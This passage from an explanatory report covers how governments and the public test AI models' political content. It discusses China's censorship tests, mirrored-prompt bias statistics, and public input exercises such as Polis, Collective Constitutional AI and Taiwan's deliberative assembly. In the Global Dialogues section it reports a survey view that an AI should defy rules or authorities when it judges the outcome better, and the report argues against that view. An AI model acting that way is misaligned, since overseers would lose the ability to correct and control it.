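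The pass rate is lenient on any one subject. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions. If 50 out of 2,000 questions concern subversion, a model can fail all of them and still score 97.5% on the whole bank. The refusal tests do more to enforce political control. A model has to refuse nearly all the forbidden questions, but it can't pass by avoiding politics, because the questions it must answer include ones on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". It has to discuss these subjects acceptably, which may help explain why Chinese models so often recite official positions instead of declining to answer.

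Official content also appears in tests of ordinary knowledge. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) found that CMMLU, a benchmark built from real Chinese exam questions, has a "security study" section on subjects such as China's military and American strategy. A foreign developer who uses CMMLU only to test how well a model understands Chinese might end up rewarding answers that suit the Chinese state.

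### Testing with mirrored prompts

Testers can avoid some arguments about the right answer by comparing how a model treats two opposite requests. Vought mentions this method, "testing prompt pairs", as an example of what a company might do. One prompt might ask for a speech in favour of raising inheritance tax, and the other for a speech in favour of cutting it. The tester puts each prompt to the model in a new conversation, so the first answer can't influence the second. Graders then assess both answers on whether the model wrote the speech, how good it was, and whether the model added a warning. It helps to have graders with different politics, since they can't avoid seeing which side a speech is on.

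Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs and simply counts whether the model helped.

| | Helps with the right-leaning request | Refuses the right-leaning request |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with the left-leaning request | 70 | 14 |
| Refuses the left-leaning request | 6 | 10 |

The model helped with 84 left-leaning requests and 76 right-leaning ones, a gap of 8 percentage points. The test uses only the 20 pairs that the model treated differently, because the other 80 are not evidence of which side it favours. Of those 20, 14 favoured the left. If the model were even-handed, each of the 20 would be equally likely to favour either side, and the chance of 14 or more favouring the left would be about 5.8%. The tester doubles this because a lean to the right would also have counted as bias, which gives a p-value of about 0.12. An even-handed model would therefore produce a split at least this lopsided roughly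 one time in nine. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real, so this gap may be chance.

This result does not show that the model is fair, because the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 point in favour of the right to about 17 in favour of the left. With 400 pairs in the same proportions, the split would be 56 to 24 and the p-value would be below 0.001. A tester needs roughly 250 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size. A company can therefore reduce the chance of detecting a gap by running a small test, and the American guidance sets no minimum number of pairs.

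A critic can cheat in the opposite way. If they test an even-handed model on 20 separate topics and count any p-value below 0.05 as bias, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64%. Testers should decide on the topics and the number of pairs in advance, and publish the results for all of them.

Mirrored prompts suit disagreements about values much better than disagreements about facts. A model that writes equally convincing essays for and against the existence of the Uyghur camps treats both sides the same, but the essay denying the camps is false. The two American principles can conflict here, because truth-seeking sometimes requires a model to treat two sides differently. Mirrored prompts also fail to flag a model that refuses both requests in every pair, since it treats the two sides equally. And many countries have more than two political sides. In the German voting-advice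 study, the model's treatment of small parties was as revealing as its treatment of the AfD, and a single left-right comparison could have missed how it treated the small parties.

### What separates a fair test from official doctrine

Publishing the rules is necessary but not enough to make a test fair. China publishes its risk categories, sample sizes and pass marks, which is more than the American purchasing rules offer, yet its test is still the least fair of the three. Outsiders also need to see the questions and the instructions to graders. To stop developers from training on the questions, the US center could publish only a sample, or release old ones as it replaces them. Releasing old questions would work well with a question bank that changes every month, as China's is supposed to.

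Fairness also requires a government to apply the test to its friends and to itself. The center did give American models the same questions about China, and they didn't score zero. The American Security Project's *ASP Report on CCP Propaganda in U.S. AI Responses* goes further, reporting signs of bias towards CCP viewpoints in five popular models, not all of them Chinese. But the center's published scores don't cover misleading claims by the American government. Without that comparison, the results can show that a model repeats the Chinese government's claims, but not whether American models are any better at resisting the American government's claims.

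People outside the government should be able to repeat a sound test. This is relatively easy for open-weight models, and SpeechMap's agreement with the center about R1-0528 is reassuring. However, researchers who use different questions can confirm only that a model is heavily censored, not whether 26% was the right figure for Kimi.

The hardest requirement is to leave room for reasonable disagreement. A tester can use evidence to mark a model wrong for denying that the Uyghur camps existed, but the view that America should sell fewer weapons to Taiwan is an opinion, even if Beijing shares it. Some of Beijing's talking points are true, such as the claim that hundreds of millions of Chinese people have escaped poverty. A test that penalises a model for agreeing with Beijing, whether or not Beijing is right, enforces a doctrine of its own. The center's first report counted "inaccurate and misleading"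 narratives, but its second describes the score in terms of "talking points". This may only be a difference in wording, and publishing the questions would show whether it is.

China's test fails this requirement completely, because it treats some criticism of the political system as a safety defect. American purchasing rules are much milder, and a government must be able to choose what it buys. But developers usually sell nearly the same model to everyone, so a change made to please federal buyers could also reach the public.

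### Should governments do this at all?

Perhaps governments should not test models' political content. Officials have a stake in the answers, especially when a chatbot is asked whether the government's policies are working. Companies also know that the government scoring them can buy their products or, as Anthropic found in June 2026, take those products off the market in an evening. Even a score without a penalty could make a developer more cautious about criticising those in power. And a government that designs a fair test can't stop its successor from rewriting the questions. On this view, it is safer never to set up such tests, particularly since non-profits and think tanks are already testing public models.

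The best argument for government testing is that a government that uses chatbots can't avoid judging their political content. If a benefits office puts one on its website, somebody has to check that it doesn't mislead claimants or favour a party, and taking the supplier's word for it isn't neutral either. Testing also has a security purpose when a foreign state deliberately shapes the answers of widely used models. That is a good reason to test models, but a weaker one for officials to do the testing. The center did not publish one set of results for months and later published reports without political scores, while outside groups published theirs.

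Whether a government can test a model's political content fairly probably depends on how much officials try to decide. They can fairly check factual claims against published evidence and measure how differently a model responds when the political sides in a prompt are swapped. They are badly placed to certify that a model is neutral, because that requires deciding which disagreements are legitimate. A government could instead pay universities to run the tests, with funding fixed for several years and freedom to publish. People from several parties would approve the questions, and a low score would carry no penalty.

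## How can the public help decide what is tested?

An institute can ask ordinary people what they want from AI models and turn the answers into a test that it can score. Anthropic, OpenAI, a few non-profits and Taiwan's government have all tried parts of this since 2023, and it has proved quite practical. But the organisers were usually free to ignore what people told them.

### From opinions to a scored test

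Suppose UK AISI wants the public's help with a test of the advice that chatbots give voters. It could go about it like this:

1. It invites people at random and selects about 1,000 who match the population by age, sex, region and education.
2. The participants read a short briefing and question experts who disagree with one another.
3. They vote on one another's statements, such as "a chatbot should say when the rules depend on where you live", and can add their own.
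4. Software groups the people who vote alike, and the institute keeps the statements that every group tends to support.
5. Staff turn each statement into something a grader can check. An answer about postal votes might earn a point for mentioning that the rules differ in Northern Ireland. Participants then check that the criteria still say what they meant.
6. Several models answer the same questions, and graders mark the answers against the criteria.
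7. The institute publishes the results, the criteria and the statements it left out, with its reasons.

Writing the criteria takes the most care. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes a study in which community members helped write the criteria for judging images of objects from their own culture. Their help can make a test more valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to, particularly for objects with little data available to models. Detailed live sessions also brought out participants' deeper wishes for how their culture should appear. Quicker methods would reach more people, but it is unclear how much of that depth they would keep.

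*LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, warns that language models used as graders have hidden biases that careful prompting doesn't remove. The network of institutes had similar trouble with its automatic graders, so people should grade at least a sample of the answers.

### Finding what different groups share

The voting and grouping steps already exist in Polis, an online tool on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how it scores them. For each group, take the number of people who agreed and add 1, then divide by the number who voted plus 2. Multiply the results for all the groups:

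score = (agree₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agree₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

The extra 1 and 2 matter only when few people have voted. A group with no votes counts as 50%, and a group of two voters who both agree counts as 75% rather than 100%.

Now suppose there is one group of 900 people and another of 100, and everybody votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in the large group | Agree in the small group | Agree overall | Score |
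|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 | 20 | 83% | 0.19 |
| B | 630 | 68 | 70% | 0.47 |

Statement A scores 811/902 × 21/102, or about 0.90 × 0.21. Statement B scores 631/902 × 69/102, or about 0.70 × 0.68. A simple vote would favour A, but B scores more than twice as high because most people in both groups support it.

The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. If the software had treated all 1,000 people as a single group, A would have won by 0.83 to 0.70. Scores from different exercises aren't comparable, because the score also depends on the number of groups. Support of 85% in every group gives a score of about 0.72 with two groups but 0.52 with four.

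Under this system, a minority can block a statement but can't get one adopted by itself. Suppose 95 people in the small group want models tested in Bengali, but only 360 in the large group agree because the rest don't see why it matters. The statement scores 0.38 and loses to B. This is another reason to treat tests for discrimination as a fixed minimum that no vote can remove.

### What companies did with the public's views

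Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis in 2023 to ask Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's "constitution", the list of principles it used in training. The cut-off score was 0.723, which required about 85% support in each of the two opinion groups that Polis found.

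Roughly half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality, and on being easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well as Anthropic's at language and maths. Human raters found Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, by a margin that on the usual scale means it would win about 53% of comparisons.

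The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed the public's principles. An institute could measure this by using the public's statements as grading criteria. It could also use them to test models from companies that never consulted the public.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) came closer to a test. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained their choices and wrote their own grading criteria. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and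 rejected the rest. It didn't ask the participants whether its final wording matched what they had meant.

### Tests built from public views

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes Global Dialogues, in which people around the world discuss AI online. Sessions last 15 to 60 minutes, according to the project's *Global Dialogues* page. The organisation reports six dialogues in 2025, with over 10,000 participants from more than 70 countries. However, its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* counts only about 4,000 people over four rounds, so the two totals seem inconsistent unless the other rounds were much bigger.

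Some of the answers show why an institute can't base its pass marks on public opinion alone. In one dialogue, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. In another result, 28% thought an AI system should go against the rules or the authorities when it concludes that doing so would lead to a better outcome. These views are worth knowing about, but they would be a poor reason for an institute to stop testing whether models obey human oversight.

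The Collective Intelligence Project's testing platform, Weval, lets people without technical training write evaluations. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 grading criteria for a test of political bias, and the project reports over 70% consensus across the groups on what counts as bias. A fair political test needs people from several parties to approve its questions, and this process comes close to that. A good deal of disagreement remains, so testers should report scores on the disputed criteria separately.

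Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the organisation and local groups tested models on practical questions about civic life. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt explained the local context. Local people are likely to notice such failures sooner than a team in London or Washington would.

The organisation says that the British and American institutes used Global Dialogues to help shape their evaluation agendas, but it doesn't name a test that either changed. It also worked with UK AISI on the study of chatbots and political knowledge. Members of the public took part in that study as subjects but didn't choose its questions.

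### When a government asks

Taiwan is the most direct example of a government asking the public what a state testing body should measure. It opened its AI Product and System Evaluation Center in December 2023, and in March 2024 it held an online assembly on how AI affects "information integrity" (broadly, whether people can rely on the information they see).

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* explains that officials sent 200,000 text messages, received 1,760 valid replies and selected participants by age, gender and region. The 447 people who took part watched two short videos and discussed policy proposals in 44 small groups. Each group put forward two questions for a panel of experts, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024). The organisers surveyed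 participants before and after the event, a method called deliberative polling.

After the discussion, 87.9% of participants wanted the evaluation center to add criteria for information integrity. Average support had barely changed, rising from 8.14 to 8.19 out of 10. But support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points, to 55.6%. An ordinary opinion poll would have recorded 83% support for disclosure without showing how much of it was weak. This is good evidence for letting people discuss a question before they answer it.

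In April 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs met with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were positive about submitting models to the center. It is less clear whether the center adopted the criteria people had asked for. According to a later Taiwan News report, the center had assessed 163 language models on their grasp of traditional Chinese, understanding of Taiwanese society and alignment with Taiwan's values. Information integrity isn't listed by name, though the test of values may cover some of it.

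Audrey Tang, who was digital minister at the time, goes further and says that the assembly's proposals on advertising became law, and that deepfake investment scams then fell by more than 94%. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) confirms that an anti-fraud law took effect on 31 July that year. But in its account of the assembly, the ministry says the cabinet had already drafted the bill, which matched what participants wanted. The assembly may well have helped the bill pass, but this doesn't show that it caused the law, let alone the fall in scams. Tang says the ministry has since made such assemblies routine for new kinds of AI risk.

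The American institute consulted a much narrower group. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) describes a meeting on 13 September 2024 at which the institute's leaders and staff heard from people at 15 universities, research bodies and campaign groups. The participants wanted a clearer mission, attention to present harms such as bias, and a way to collect reports of harm from around the world. They were experts and advocates, not a sample of the public, and the institute didn't have to respond to their recommendations. Nine months later, it received a remit centred on national security and industry, which was close to the opposite of what they had asked for.

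### How much power passes to the public?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for comparing such exercises, the Democracy Levels. It runs from L0 to L5 according to how much decision-making power an organisation hands over. The examples below apply it to an institute.

| Level | What the public does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Staff choose every test |
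| L1 | Informs the decision | A panel suggests tests, and staff use what they like |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | A panel writes a list of tests, which staff run unless they veto one under rules set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Staff must run every test on the list that is feasible and legal |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | A new panel meets whenever models pass an agreed level of ability |
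| L5 | Also decides how the system works | Public bodies decide when panels meet and what they may decide |

Ovadya and colleagues rate Collective Constitutional AI as L1. They note that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. OpenAI's survey and Taiwan's assembly also look like L1.

The scale measures how much power a process has, not how good the process is, so a higher level isn't always better. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, although it wasn't designed to represent the public. A badly informed panel at L3 could commit an institute to a year of useless tests. Ovadya and colleagues therefore want organisers to judge separately whether a process is representative, well informed and hard to manipulate.

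Critics object that at L1 nobody has a duty to act on the results. Abiri (2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*) points out that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 doesn't mention the company's earlier experiment with public input. He says Anthropic had shown that public input works and then ignored the evidence. That may be slightly unfair, since Anthropic had used one clause from the experiment, and other ideas from it could have influenced the constitution without being mentioned. But outsiders can't tell whether they did, and Anthropic isn't required to explain.

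L2 seems the best level for an institute to aim for. Before recruiting panel members, it could promise either to run the tests the panel specifies or to publish, within, say, three months, its reasons for refusing. This would cost very little and would leave staff free to reject a test that can't work. A minister could still cancel the promise, so a legal duty to reply would be safer.

### Can a few hundred people speak for a country?

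The usual samples are less representative than they look. Taiwan's organisers matched participants to the population by age, gender and region, but about 88% of them had a degree. The organisers also wanted about half to use a computer or the internet at work, as in the national workforce, but 93% did. Fewer than 1% of the text messages received a valid reply, and people who reply are probably unusual in other ways too. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

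The people missing from a panel often know something the testers don't, such as what happens when somebody with little English asks a chatbot about benefits. Recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't help. Institutes would do better to set quotas for education level, pay people for their time, offer sessions in person and work with the groups most exposed to a particular harm. Even a flawed panel would probably be more varied than the staff who choose the tests now.

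Organisers can also steer the result unintentionally. In Taiwan, 85.3% of participants agreed that large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must therefore have agreed with both statements, although only one of the two can be primarily responsible. A minister could cite whichever figure supported their preferred policy.

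Moderators can also steer the process through the statements they remove. Huang and colleagues cut the 1,127 statements they received to 275. Most of the cuts were probably harmless, since they removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse. But they also removed the idea that AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot couldn't do so. An AI agent with access to email now could, and a panel might well want somebody to test whether it does. The best protection is for an independent body to run the process, let participants add to the agenda, and publish every deleted statement with the reason. Huang and colleagues did publish their anonymised data, which makes this criticism possible.

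People don't need technical expertise to help decide what is tested. Taiwan's participants answered an average of 3.5 quiz questions correctly before the assembly and 4.0 after it, so an afternoon of discussion didn't turn them into experts. But a panel can say that a chatbot should admit when it is unsure without knowing how to set a token limit.

Paying participants is fairly cheap. Huang and colleagues paid the people who rated their models at least $15.50 an hour. At that rate, paying 1,000 people for three hours would cost $46,500, about as much as 280 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Recruitment and staff time would add to this, especially if people wrote the criteria in live sessions. Time is a bigger problem than money. No institute could assemble a panel in the few days it has with an unreleased model, so the panel would have to meet in advance.

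### Which choices suit the public?

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for letting the public make a decision is stronger when it affects third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. The safety threshold for releasing a powerful model meets all three conditions. For example, a criminal could use a chatbot to attack a hospital and harm patients who have never used one.

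| Choice | Who should lead | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms to test first | The public | People know which failures affect their lives |
| What counts as fair treatment | The public, above a legal minimum | It is a question of values, but minorities need protection |
| How much risk to accept | Elected politicians, after hearing from a public panel | Expertise can estimate a risk but can't say whether it is worth taking |
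| Prompts, tools and number of runs | Experts | A technical mistake can make the result meaningless |
| Weapons questions and undisclosed security flaws | Experts with security clearance | Publishing them could help an attacker |

Acceptable risk is the hardest of these to put to a panel. People struggle to think about a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster, and their answer may depend on whether the organisers mention the deaths or the medical benefits first. A panel also has no mandate to accept a danger on everyone else's behalf, so the final decision should rest with people whom voters can remove. The panel can still give those decision-makers the reasons its members gave after hearing both sides, which a poll can't.

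The public can help set an institute's priorities even if its tests stay secret. A panel would not need to see the test questions to decide whether the institute should spend more time on biological weapons or on fraud against pensioners. If the panel met once a year, its priorities would already be set when the next model arrived, so testers could start work the same day.
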